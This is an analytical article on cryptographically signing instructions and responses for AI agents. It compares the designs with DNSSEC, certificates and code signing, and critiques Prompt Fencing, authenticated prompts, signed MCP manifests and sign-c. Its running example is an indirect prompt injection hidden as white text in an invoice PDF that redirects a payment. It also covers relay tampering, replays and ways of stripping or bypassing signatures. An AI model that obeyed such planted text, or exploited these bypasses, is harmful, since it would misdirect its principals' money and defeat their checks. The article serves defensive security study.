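# Signing instructions to AI agents: what DNSSEC, web certificates and code signing show about how it would fail

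## What it means to sign an instruction to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions, often over many steps, such as searching, reading email, editing files and moving money. Its instructions arrive as text, and so does nearly everything else it reads. Signing an instruction means attaching a cryptographic value that lets software check who issued the instruction and whether anyone has changed it since. An agent that acts only on signed instructions should ignore any that an attacker has planted.

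Suppose a company's accounts department runs such an agent, and a manager sends it the message "pay invoice 4471". The message travels through a relay, a service that forwards messages and can read them. The agent finds the invoice, opens the PDF and reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details. The PDF also contains a line that an attacker wrote in white type on a white background, which says that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment should go to a different account.

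The manager's message is an instruction, while the PDF is only for the agent to read. A clerk would rarely confuse the two, but a language model easily can.

### One stream of text

Before the model produces anything, the software around it assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the manager's message and the text extracted from the PDF, which is a tool output (whatever a tool returns to the agent). These sources deserve very different levels of trust. Yet the software joins them into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works on, and the same layers of the model process all of it, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. The architecture does not strictly separate instructions from data. David C writes more bluntly, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National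 Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

Developers use role tags to mark which parts of a prompt come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train the model to give user text more weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels hold. They wrapped identical text in different tags and trained classifiers to identify, from the model's internal states, which role the model assigned to it. When they then gave the model text written the way users write but tagged as tool output, it still registered mostly as user text. A hostile instruction that sounds like a manager's can therefore gain a manager's authority, however it is tagged. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering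 that creates no hard security boundary.

In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the application, from indirect injection, where the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, document or tool response that the application later retrieves. The white line in the invoice is an indirect injection. It works only if the attacker controls some of the outside data and the instruction survives processing on its way into the prompt. A PDF reader that discarded invisible text would have stopped this attempt.

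David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks they may never get one. That leaves safeguards outside the model, and signatures are one candidate.

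The relay could also change 4471 to 4417 before the agent sees the message. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, doesn't prevent this because it protects each connection separately. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies relays that sit between agents and model providers. By design, these relays end the client's encrypted session, open a new one to the provider and can read everything in between. From outside, an agent cannot tell whether a relay has changed a message. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatures running from sender to receiver would fix this, but someone would have to create, store and replace private keys inside agent software, which is itself prone to leaking what it holds.

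In the invoice case, a signature should expose a relay that rewrites the manager's message and stop the line in the PDF from passing as a message from the manager. It is well suited to exposing the relay. Stopping the line in the PDF is harder, because the agent still has to read the invoice, whether or not it is signed.

### Making and checking a signature

The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, approves three families of algorithm: RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA. At a high level, all three work in the same three steps.

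1. **Make keys.** The signer generates a pair of mathematically linked keys: a private key *sk*, which stays secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have.
2. **Sign.** The signer's software runs the message *m* through a hash function *H*, which condenses a message of any length into a short digest. It then computes the signature from the digest and the private key: σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)). (EdDSA in its ordinary form takes the message itself as input.)
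3. **Verify.** The verifier, meaning the software that checks, computes the digest of the message it actually received and runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), σ). The answer is yes or no.

Signatures are designed so that nobody without *sk* can produce a valid signature on a different message. Suppose the manager's phone holds the private key. If the relay changes one digit of the invoice number, the digest changes and verification fails. If the attacker copies the manager's signature into the PDF, it won't match the attacker's text. But if someone sends the complete, genuine message "pay invoice 4471" twice, it verifies both times, unless the signed text includes a serial number or a time that the verifier also checks.

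Ordinary software checks the signatures, without involving the language model. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025), for instance, signs each segment of a prompt together with a label for how far to trust it, and puts a gateway in front of the model to reject any prompt with a bad signature. Most of the appeal is that a signature check has a definite answer, whereas deciding whether a sentence in a PDF "looks like" an attack takes judgement, and attackers can keep rephrasing it.

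### Certificates and chains of trust

Verifying a signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. NIST points out that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

A certificate fills this gap. It is a signed statement, valid for a set period, that a public key belongs to a named party. A certificate authority (CA) checks the party's identity and issues the certificate. For the invoice agent, the CA could be the company's IT department, which would certify that a public key belongs to the manager in accounts.

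But the certificate carries a signature too, and the verifier needs a key to check that one. This regress ends at a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof because somebody installed it in advance. A chain of trust leads from the anchor to the key that signed the message. For example, the company's root key signs the key of a CA in the finance department, the CA signs the manager's certificate, and the manager's key signs the payment order. The verifier checks every link. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's standard profile for certificates, explains that such chains are needed because a verifier starts with only a limited number of CA keys that it can be sure of. The anchor itself has to reach the verifier by some other secure route, a step that no signature can verify.

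Each certificate includes an expiry date in its signed contents. After that date, a verifier should reject the certificate even though its signature is still mathematically valid. Expiry limits how long a mistake or theft can do damage, but it also means someone has to renew the certificate in time.

Revocation means declaring a certificate or key invalid before it expires. This may be necessary when the manager leaves the company or loses the phone with the private key on it. In the method Cooper sets out, the CA regularly publishes a signed and dated list of the serial numbers it has revoked, and the verifier fetches a "suitably recent" copy and checks whether the certificate is on it. The CA might issue a new list hourly, daily or weekly. With a weekly list, a thief who has the manager's phone could have most of a week to sign orders that still verify, and longer if the agent's software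 doesn't fetch the list.

### Four systems that already work this way

**DNSSEC** protects the Domain Name System, the internet's directory for turning names such as example.de into addresses. The operator of each zone (a portion of the name space, such as .de) signs its records. Resolvers, the servers that look names up for users, check the signatures along a chain from the root of the system to .de and on to example.de. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that the signature travels with the record, so a copy that has passed through many caches is as checkable as a fresh one. When the check fails, the system fails closed, meaning that the resolver must reject the record and return an error, and the user gets no address. Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005) distinguish four outcomes in *RFC 4033*. A record is secure if every signature verifies, and bogus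 if it should have verified and didn't. It is insecure if the parent zone supplies signed proof that the zone below is unsigned, and indeterminate if no trust anchor covers it. An agent would need similar distinctions, since the supplier's PDF may lack a signature because the supplier doesn't sign its invoices, while the manager's message may lack one because the relay stripped it off.

The "https" in a web address relies on **web certificates**. A certificate authority (CA) checks that an applicant controls a domain name, then signs a certificate that ties the name to the website's public key. The browser checks the certificate when it connects, starting from root keys that come with the browser or operating system. If the check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning, which the user can often click past. Cooper already allowed for limits in users' "sophistication and attentiveness"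 and wanted software to do the checking for them. The certificate secures the connection but doesn't sign the page, so a relay in the middle can have valid certificates and still alter the text. DNSSEC instead signs the data itself, whatever route it travels by.

**Code signing** covers programs, updates and software packages. The publisher signs the file, usually with a key certified by a CA or a platform owner such as Apple, and the operating system or package manager checks the signature before installing or running the file. If the check fails, the system may refuse to continue or may warn the user and let them proceed, depending on the platform and its settings. Of the three systems, code signing is the most similar to signing an instruction to an agent, because a signed program also tells a machine what to do.

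**Content credentials** are signed metadata attached to a photograph, video or document. They record where the file came from and how it has been edited, in a format called C2PA. The camera, editing program or image generator signs them, and a website or viewing application that supports the format may check them. The system fails open, or nearly so, because a viewer that finds invalid credentials reports the problem but generally still shows the picture. A file that never had credentials, or has lost them, looks like any other file.

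### The question, and three properties to keep apart

Signed prompts are too new to show how often, or in what ways, agents that act only on validly signed instructions would fail. As recently as November 2025, Peh presented Prompt Fencing as the first work to apply signatures directly to the components of a prompt. Older systems provide more evidence, since the current form of DNSSEC dates from 2005 and the certificate format used on the web dates from 1988. Operators of these systems have lost keys, certified the wrong people and locked out legitimate users. Agents that rely on signatures would need the same working parts, so they could fail in similar ways.

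What counts as a failure depends on what people expect a signature to deliver, and they tend to run three properties together.

A message is authentic if it came from the stated signer and was not altered. A valid signature is direct evidence of this, as long as the private key stayed secret and the certificate names the right person.

Authority is whether that signer is entitled to order the action. Suppose invoice 4471 is for $80,000 and the manager may approve payments only up to $10,000. The agent shouldn't pay, even though the signature verifies. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat authentication and authorization as separate problems for agents, and list tracking the origin of user prompts and data inputs as another area of interest. The work is at an early stage. In November 2026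 the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI for "Super Intelligence"), still listed its status as soliciting comments.

The attacker behind the white line is also borrowing authority, since the agent has the right to move the company's money and the attacker does not. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its own privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C describes language models as inherently confusable deputies.

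Harmlessness is whether carrying out the instruction would do damage. An authentic order from an authorized manager can still be harmful, for example if the manager was fooled by a fake invoice. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction for attestation, a signed proof of which program a machine is running, which they say establishes "code identity, not benignity". The supplier's signature on the PDF likewise wouldn't show that its contents are harmless. If the attacker had got into the supplier's invoicing software before it signed the invoice, the invoice would still verify with the white line in it.

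## How prompts, tool outputs and model responses are signed

Signed-Prompt, which Xuchen Suo proposed in early 2024, replaces sensitive commands with strings that nobody would type by accident. Despite its name, it uses no cryptography. When an authorized user writes "pay", the application swaps in a made-up word such as "qzvoth" before the text reaches the model, and the developers train or instruct the model to treat only "qzvoth" as a payment order. An attacker who writes "pay" in a PDF should then be unable to trigger a payment.

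The made-up word works like a password. It isn't tied to the rest of the message, so a relay that reads it once can attach it to any invoice number. The model also does the checking, and it is the part of the system that attackers know how to fool. Most later designs move the check into ordinary software and tie it to the exact text. But they sign very different things, so some catch the relay that rewrites the manager's message, some catch the white line in the PDF, and some catch neither.

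### Hashes in the prompt

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) proposed wrapping every model input in a tag that contains a short hash. The application computes the hash from the input's content, origin and metadata, and can reject an input whose hash no longer matches. A plain hash has no key, so anyone who knows those three things can compute it. Neelou and colleagues compare their scheme to HMAC, a kind of hash that mixes in a secret key, but they don't specify who would hold such a key.

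One of the paper's worked cases is almost exactly the invoice attack, and the paper lists what each part of the framework would contribute against it. The hashes would give investigators a history to check afterwards. Other parts, such as limiting the agent to read-only work or requiring a person to confirm bank details, would have to stop the payment. This division of labour is fair and recurs in most of the designs below.

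### Prompt Fencing

Peh's Prompt Fencing uses real signatures. A fence is a tuple (*C*, *M*, σ), where *C* is a segment of the prompt, *M* is metadata about it, and

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*C* ‖ *M*)).

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them. The metadata must include a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted), and may include the source and the time. Because the signature covers content and metadata together, nobody without the key can move a "trusted" label onto different text.

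For the invoice agent, the application would put the standing instructions in one fence, rated trusted, and the PDF text in another, rated untrusted. It would sign both with its own key, and the supplier would sign nothing. The signature on the PDF's fence would therefore show that the application labelled the text untrusted, but not that the text came from the supplier.

A gateway then checks the prompt before the model reads it:

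1. It separates each fence into content, metadata and signature.
2. It puts the metadata into canonical form, the one agreed byte representation over which signer and verifier both compute the hash. Here that means sorting the attributes alphabetically and removing spare whitespace.
3. It verifies the signature.
4. If any fence fails, it rejects the whole prompt.

The model receives the segments with their labels still attached. The gateway may remove the signature values, since the model doesn't use them. No current model is trained to respect fences, so the application also adds rules at the top of the prompt that tell the model to follow instructions only from trusted fences and to treat everything in untrusted ones as data.

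An attacker can respond in two ways. The first is to write a fake fence inside the PDF and label it trusted. The gateway should catch this every time, because the attacker doesn't have the key. Peh tried it once, and the gateway rejected the prompt.

The attacker's other option is to ignore the fences and write a persuasive instruction, as with the white line. Every signature still verifies, because the application signed the PDF text, including the white line. Whether the attack works depends on whether the model follows the label.

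Peh's main experiment measured this second case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated restaurant reviews, half of which contained a planted instruction, such as to output a rating of 100. Without fences, the attack succeeded in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude and 119 of 150 on Gemini, or 260 of 300 overall. With fences and the added rules, the attack succeeded in 0 of 300.

The signatures can't have caused that drop, since all of them verified. The fenced prompts had labels and firm rules about those labels, which the plain prompts lacked. Unsigned labels with the same rules might have worked equally well, but Peh didn't test them. The result is decent evidence that two models from 2025 will follow a clear rule against a crude attack. It conflicts somewhat with Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a text's role more by its style than by its tag, and a cleverer attack might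 bring that weakness back. Even for attacks of this exact kind, zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%.

Peh also lists indirect injection among the attacks that the experiments did not cover. The test resembles the invoice case more than that exclusion suggests, because the planted lines sat inside text that the model had to analyse. But the model only had to output a number. It had no tools, retrieved no documents and took no further steps in which a partly accepted instruction could affect its behaviour.

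Running time is not much of an obstacle. Making and checking the fences for 100 samples took 0.224 seconds, or 2.24 milliseconds per request, which was 0.043% of the total running time. Most of the 0.224 seconds went on handling XML and running JavaScript, and little on cryptography.

### Stopping replays

Fences can carry a timestamp, but the verification procedure that Peh specifies never compares it with the clock. Peh also recommends signing system prompts once and caching them indefinitely. So if an attacker got hold of a genuine trusted fence containing last month's order to pay invoice 4471 and slipped it into a new prompt, it would verify again. This is a replay attack, and there are three usual defences:

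- **A nonce** is a random value that the signer uses only once. The verifier rejects any it has seen before, so it has to remember all of them, or at least all the recent ones.
- **A timestamp** lets the verifier reject old messages without remembering anything. It needs reasonably accurate clocks, and a copy sent within the permitted window still gets through.
- **A sequence number** goes up by one with each message, and the verifier accepts only the number it expects. This leaves no window, but signer and verifier have to keep count together, and a lost or duplicated message can put them out of step.

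In each case the signature has to cover the extra value, or an attacker could just write in a fresh one.

### Authenticated prompts

An agent breaks the manager's instruction, "pay invoice 4471", into smaller prompts, such as "open invoice 4471" and "send $4,200 to this account". The manager never signed these prompts. The model generated them after reading the PDF, so the white line would affect them.

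*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) signs these intermediate prompts too and attaches a set of permissions that can only shrink. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which sells the platform on which the two built their system.

An authenticated prompt has five parts, *P* = (text, id, parent, policy, σ), where σ is a signature over the other four, made with the agent's private key. When the agent derives a child prompt from a parent, the child carries copies of the text, identifier and signature of both the parent and the root prompt, which is the user's original request. A verifier can therefore trace any tool call back to the request that started it. Each prompt stores only its parent and root, so the record it carries doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

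The policy has a set of allowed resources *A*, a set of denied resources *D* and a list of constraints *C*, such as a spending limit. The child's policy combines the parent's with those of the tool (*t*) and the organisation (*o*):

- *A*′ = *A* ∩ *A*ₜ ∩ *A*ₒ, so the child may do only what all three allow.
- *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*ₜ ∪ *D*ₒ, so the child may not do anything that any of them denies.
- *C*′ is the strictest version of each constraint.

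For the invoice, the policies might look like this:

| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's prompt | Read invoices; pay known accounts; pay new accounts | Edit supplier records | $10,000 |
| Payment tool | Pay known accounts; pay new accounts | Nothing | $25,000 |
| Company | Read invoices; pay known accounts; edit supplier records | Pay new accounts | $50,000 |
| Resulting child prompt | Pay known accounts | Edit supplier records; pay new accounts | $10,000 |

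Suppose the white line fools the model into generating a request for the payment tool to send $4,200 to the attacker's account. The agent's software signs the request, because it signs whatever the model produces. Code in front of the tool, called a policy enforcement point, looks up the agent's public key in a registry and confirms that the signature is valid. It then works out the combined policy, finds "pay new accounts" among the denied resources and refuses the request. The model receives ordinary text throughout, and the check works whether or not the model respects a label.

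The policy stopped the payment here, and the signature was there to ensure that nobody had swapped in a looser policy along the way. Rajagopalan and Rao credit signature verification with defeating injection, which seems overstated, because an injected instruction gets a valid signature as soon as the agent acts on it.

Their central result, the monotonic restriction theorem, holds that permissions never grow along a chain of prompts. Write π(*P*) for the set of operations that prompt *P* permits, meaning those whose resource is in *A* and not in *D*, and which satisfy *C*. Then for any chain *P*₀ → *P*₁ → … → *P*ₙ,

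π(*P*ⱼ) ⊆ π(*P*ᵢ) whenever *i* < *j*.

The proof is short, and *Authenticated Workflows*, a companion paper (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), sketches it a little more fully. If a child permits an operation, the operation's resource is in *A*′, which is a subset of *A*, so the parent allows it. The resource is not in *D*′, which contains everything in *D*, so the parent doesn't deny it. The operation satisfies *C*′, which is at least as strict as *C*, so it also satisfies *C*. The parent therefore permits the operation, and the same argument applies at every link.

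So no sequence of tool calls can gain a permission that the root prompt lacked, whatever the PDF contains. This guarantee is only as useful as the policy at the root. If the company in the example had no rule about new accounts, the theorem would still hold and the attacker would get the money. In the companion paper, a missing policy adds no constraints, so a company that forgets to write one gets the most permissive result. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy authoring their biggest limitation ("garbage in, garbage out"). They also don't claim to prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. For example, a white line in the PDF that redirected the payment to a different known supplier would pass every check.

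The rule that a child can never gain a permission also blocks some legitimate payments. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and the agent can't pay a genuine new account even after checking the change carefully. The companion paper rules out overrides because they would break the theorem, and suggests that administrators instead create temporary groups with time-limited permissions. Administrators who had to do that every week might well loosen the original policy.

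Rajagopalan and Rao protect the agent's memory with a hash chain. After each step the software computes

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ result),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ is the signature on the tool call and "result" is the tool output. If someone later inserts a line into the history, such as "the user is an administrator", the hashes stop matching. The tool signs its output with its own key, which shows where the output came from, though text from a genuine tool can still be hostile. Against replays, each request carries a sequence number, a timestamp and the identifier of the session it belongs to.

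Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead, but they describe only a representative attack for each category and leave the full evaluation to appendices. The companion paper reports the same detection results on 174 test cases. One of the six categories is semantic drift, in which the attacker rewords a forbidden request until it sounds harmless. Part of the defence is a validator, possibly a language model, that scores how far each child prompt has drifted from the root prompt. Rajagopalan and Rao rightly call that layer advisory, because it brings back the kind of judgement that signatures were supposed to avoid.

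### Signed tool manifests

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't require anyone to sign a tool request. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that does. The paper's manifest is a structured record of a single tool request, *M* = (*M*ᵤ, *M*ₘ, τ). *M*ᵤ holds the fields the user can see, such as the task and a request number. *M*ₘ holds the details on the model's side, such as which tool it is requesting, with what access and under which policy, and τ is the timestamp.

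In the invoice case, the software would turn the model's request into a manifest that names the payment tool and the permission to pay. It would then put the manifest into canonical form and check it against yes-or-no rules. The required fields must be present, the policy must allow this tool and this access, the timestamp must be recent, and the user's fields must agree with the model's. If any check fails, the system fails closed and does not sign the manifest. If all pass, it signs with a key kept in protected hardware. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs, and the system adds the manifest to a transparency log, an append-only record that auditors can inspect.

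The operator's own software makes this signature, so it means roughly "our rules approved this request". As with authenticated prompts, most of the protection comes from the rules. The signature prevents changes between approval and execution, and the log lets someone find out later what happened.

Jamshidi and colleagues report that verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices and that the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed and policy-breaking manifests. That figure is odd, because yes-or-no rules ought to reject all of them. At exactly 98.7%, 13 in every 1,000 bad requests would reach a tool.

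The paper's treatment of replays is also weaker than it looks. It bounds the chance of a successful replay by ε/*T*, where *T* is how long a manifest stays valid and ε is the clock uncertainty. This bound shrinks as *T* grows, but a longer validity period gives an attacker more time to resend a copied manifest. A copy of "pay invoice 4471" sent ten seconds after the original would still have a fresh enough timestamp. To catch it, the verifier would have to keep a record of the request numbers it had already accepted.

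### Provider-signed responses

None of the designs above protects the model's response on its way back to the agent, where a relay could rewrite a correct tool call.

Relays are common because they save money or get around regional restrictions. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 25 popular agents and similar applications where a custom connection made sense, 23 let users bring their own key or choose their own endpoint. It also cites a survey by Liu and colleagues (2026), who tested 428 relays sold in public markets. Nine (about 2%) injected code into responses, and 17 (about 4%) accessed credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The survey could have missed relays that misbehaved only with selected customers.

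Luo and colleagues then showed that a dishonest relay could change what an agent did while the tests and logs that developers rely on still looked normal. Their remedy, sign-c, has the model provider sign its responses. It needs a gateway in front of the model and a small program, called a shim, beside the agent:

1. The shim signs the outgoing request with the user's key, and the gateway verifies it. This catches a relay that changes 4471 to 4417.
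2. The model receives an ordinary request and produces an ordinary response.
3. The gateway signs the parts of the response that trigger actions, using the provider's key.
4. The shim recomputes the signed value from what actually arrived. If it doesn't match, the agent never sees the tool call.

Honest relays reformat the responses they carry, which can invalidate a signature over a whole response. `{"invoice": "4471", "amount": 4200}` and `{"amount":4200,"invoice":"4471"}` mean the same thing to a payment tool, but they are different bytes and so have different hashes. A signature over the raw bytes of the first version would not verify for the second, although nobody has tampered with it.

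So sign-c divides a response into prose and the fields *c* that the agent executes, and reduces *c* to a canonical form κ(*c*). This contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, plus the field that records why the model stopped. The gateway signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

where *s* is the session, *t* is the turn within it and *q* is the request. The session and turn numbers prevent anyone from replaying yesterday's response. Including the request prevents a relay from pairing a genuine response with a question that the user didn't ask.

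The contents of the canonical form have to be chosen carefully. Luo and colleagues tried different choices on 439 pairs of original and tampered responses. Verification failed as soon as a field was reordered when they signed raw bytes, and it failed on every reformatted response when they included the prose. When they left out the executed fields, it caught no tampering. Only the canonical form caught all the tampering without rejecting untampered responses. Real systems would have harder cases to settle, such as whether 4200 and 4200.0 are the same amount. Legitimate payments fail if the signer and verifier treat such cases differently, and two different actions can share one signature if the rules are too loose.

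A relay could also strip the signature, so that the response looks like one from a provider that doesn't sign. DNSSEC handles such cases with signed proof from the parent zone, while sign-c uses pinning. The shim stores a record in advance that a particular provider signs, and with which key, so it treats a missing signature from that provider as a failure. The relay can still refuse to forward anything, but the user will notice that.

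Pinning moves the problem to how the shim gets the key. The shim can fetch it directly from the provider's domain, or the key can come with the software the user installs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that neither works if the relay's operator also supplies the software.

In their tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and none of the 694 honest ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to responses that took a median of 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. The true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would matter to an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. The tests also covered only reordered fields and changed whitespace, not streaming, where the relay pieces a response together from fragments, or translation between different providers' formats. Relays routinely do both, and both are more likely to break a signature than changes in whitespace.

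sign-c also needs the provider's cooperation. In the tests, Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves. Agents that run code found in the model's prose would need a wider canonical form. Above all, the provider's signature shows only that the model produced this tool call in response to this request. If the white line has already persuaded the model to pay the attacker, the provider will sign the fraudulent payment, and the shim will accept it.

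### Signatures that Anthropic and Google already attach

Anthropic and Google both return values that they call signatures, but these values serve a different purpose from provider signing.

When a Claude model reasons before it answers, Anthropic's API encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it on the next turn so that the model can continue. The encrypted text is in a field named "signature". *Thinking encryption*, part of AWS's documentation for Claude, says the API uses this field to verify that Claude produced the reasoning.

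In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer who analyzed these blocks found no digital signature in them. They appear to use authenticated encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts a message and checks that it is unchanged. There is no public key, so only Anthropic can check them. An auditor could not use a block to confirm that a Claude model had ordered a payment, except perhaps by sending it back to the API to see whether it was accepted.

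The cryptographer's tests also show authenticity without replay protection. The API rejected a block after any change to its encrypted contents, but it accepted an unchanged block in a different conversation, and even from a different customer's account.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Customers can choose to have the API drop the mismatched block and continue instead. The check applies to all API accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

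This is probably the closest thing in wide use to an integrity check on a whole prompt. But Anthropic introduced it to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, so it protects the provider from the customer and does little for the manager. If a relay changed 4471 to 4417 in the first message and on every later turn, the check would pass, because Anthropic would only ever have seen 4417.

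It can also reject legitimate requests. Some agents shorten long conversations by summarising the earlier turns, which now causes an error unless the developer adapts. On 23 January 2026, before the new check existed, requests failed for several hours with an "invalid signature" error. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix traffic between Anthropic's service and the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

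Google's equivalent is even less of a security control. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the signatures as encrypted records of a Gemini model's reasoning, attached to its tool calls. With Gemini 3 models, the request fails if the customer's software doesn't return a signature during the current turn. When a model makes several tool calls at once, only the first carries a signature, so if it ordered payments for invoices 4471 and 4472 together, the second would have none. Google also publishes two dummy values that developers can use to skip the check, for instance when they import a conversation from another company's model.

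Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says Google enforces the signature check to improve performance when the model uses tools, so a public bypass makes sense here, though it would defeat the purpose of a security feature. The check can still break legitimate software. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's own agent toolkit appeared to strip the signatures when it saved a conversation to a database, so the agent crashed when it reloaded the history.

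### The designs side by side

| Design | What gets signed | Whose key | Who checks, and when | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | Nothing; a secret word replaces each sensitive command | None | The model, as it reads | The secret word |
| A2AS | A hash of each input's content, origin and metadata | Not specified | The application, before the model reads | Tags containing the hash, plus security rules |
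| Prompt Fencing | Each segment of the prompt, with its trust label | The application's | A gateway, before the model reads | Labelled segments, plus rules about the labels |
| Authenticated prompts | Each prompt, with its policy and its parent | The agent's; tools sign their own output | An enforcement point, before the tool runs | Ordinary text |
| Signed MCP manifests | Each tool request, with its access, policy and time | The operator's | A verifier, before the tool runs | Ordinary text |
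| sign-c | Requests, and the tool calls in responses | The user's for requests; the provider's for responses | The gateway, before the model reads; the shim, before the agent acts | Ordinary text |
| Anthropic's thinking blocks | The model's reasoning, now tied to the preceding conversation on newer models | Anthropic's secret key | Anthropic's API, on later turns | Its earlier reasoning |
| Google's thought signatures | The model's reasoning, attached to tool calls | Google's | Google's API, within the current turn | Its earlier reasoning |

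## Signed requests, payment authorisations and content credentials

In most agent signing schemes outside research papers, the agent or its owner signs something and an outside service checks it before dealing with the agent, rather than the agent checking signed instructions. A website may want to know which company's agent is visiting, and a shop may want proof that a customer agreed to a purchase. These schemes have the backing of standards bodies and some live use, but they mostly don't help the agent decide which text to obey.

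### Web Bot Auth

Suppose the invoice agent has to fetch invoice 4471 from the supplier's website. Sites that admit some automated visitors and block others usually recognise them by IP address or by the User-Agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot identifies itself. Anyone can copy a User-Agent string, and an IP address on a cloud platform doesn't reliably show who is renting the machine. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a replacement called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent's operator signs each request. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google.

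The agent's software adds three headers to the request. `Signature-Agent` gives a web address where the operator publishes its public keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which it starts and expires, and a hash that identifies the key. `Signature` holds the signature itself. The website then does the following:

1. It fetches the operator's key list from that address over HTTPS, unless it already has a recent copy.
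2. It picks the key whose hash matches the one in the request.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
4. It applies its own rules for that operator, such as a limit on requests per minute.

Nobody issues a certificate for the signing key. Verifiers rely on the web certificate of the server that publishes the key to link it to the operator, so the scheme is open to the same failures as web certificates.

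The website also has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at their own address, wait for the site to save it, and then send requests signed with that key but naming a well-known company's address. A site that looked keys up by hash alone would attribute those requests to the company. The company could neither detect nor stop this, because the site would never fetch the company's key list.

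A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request.

The signature only has to cover the name of the website and the `Signature-Agent` entry. A signature that covers nothing else is valid for any page, type of request and contents on that site until it expires, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. Someone who copied the agent's signed request for invoice 4471 could submit other forms to the supplier in the agent's name until the signature expired. Agents can also sign the page address and a digest of the contents, and sites can ask for a nonce, but the draft makes none of these compulsory. Most automated traffic only reads pages, and a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold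 outgoing data in memory before sending it. Leaving these protections optional is sensible for search crawlers but a poor choice for an agent that moves money.

Web Bot Auth authenticates the agent to a service, but the invoice that comes back is unsigned, and an instruction hidden in it in white text still reaches the model. The scheme might even help an attacker a little. Meunier and Major list "providing different content to bots" among its uses, and a hostile site could use the same ability to show a planted instruction only to a particular company's agent, so that employees who checked the page would see nothing wrong.

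The draft dates from September 2026 and belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. It replaced Meunier and Major's individual draft from August and may still change. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers, reports that some cloud agents already sign their traffic. Others work inside the user's browser or phone, where a website may be unable to distinguish them from an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for the person's confirmation, because these still help when there is no evidence of who runs the software.

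### Payment mandates

Web Bot Auth lets an online shop check whose agent is visiting, but the shop may still need proof that the customer wants to buy something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. The credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet, checks this mandate, and the card network and the merchant's payment processor may check it too.

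When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents.
2. The agent sends the cart to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls with no language model involved.
3. The user reads the cart there and signs both mandates, which contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart.
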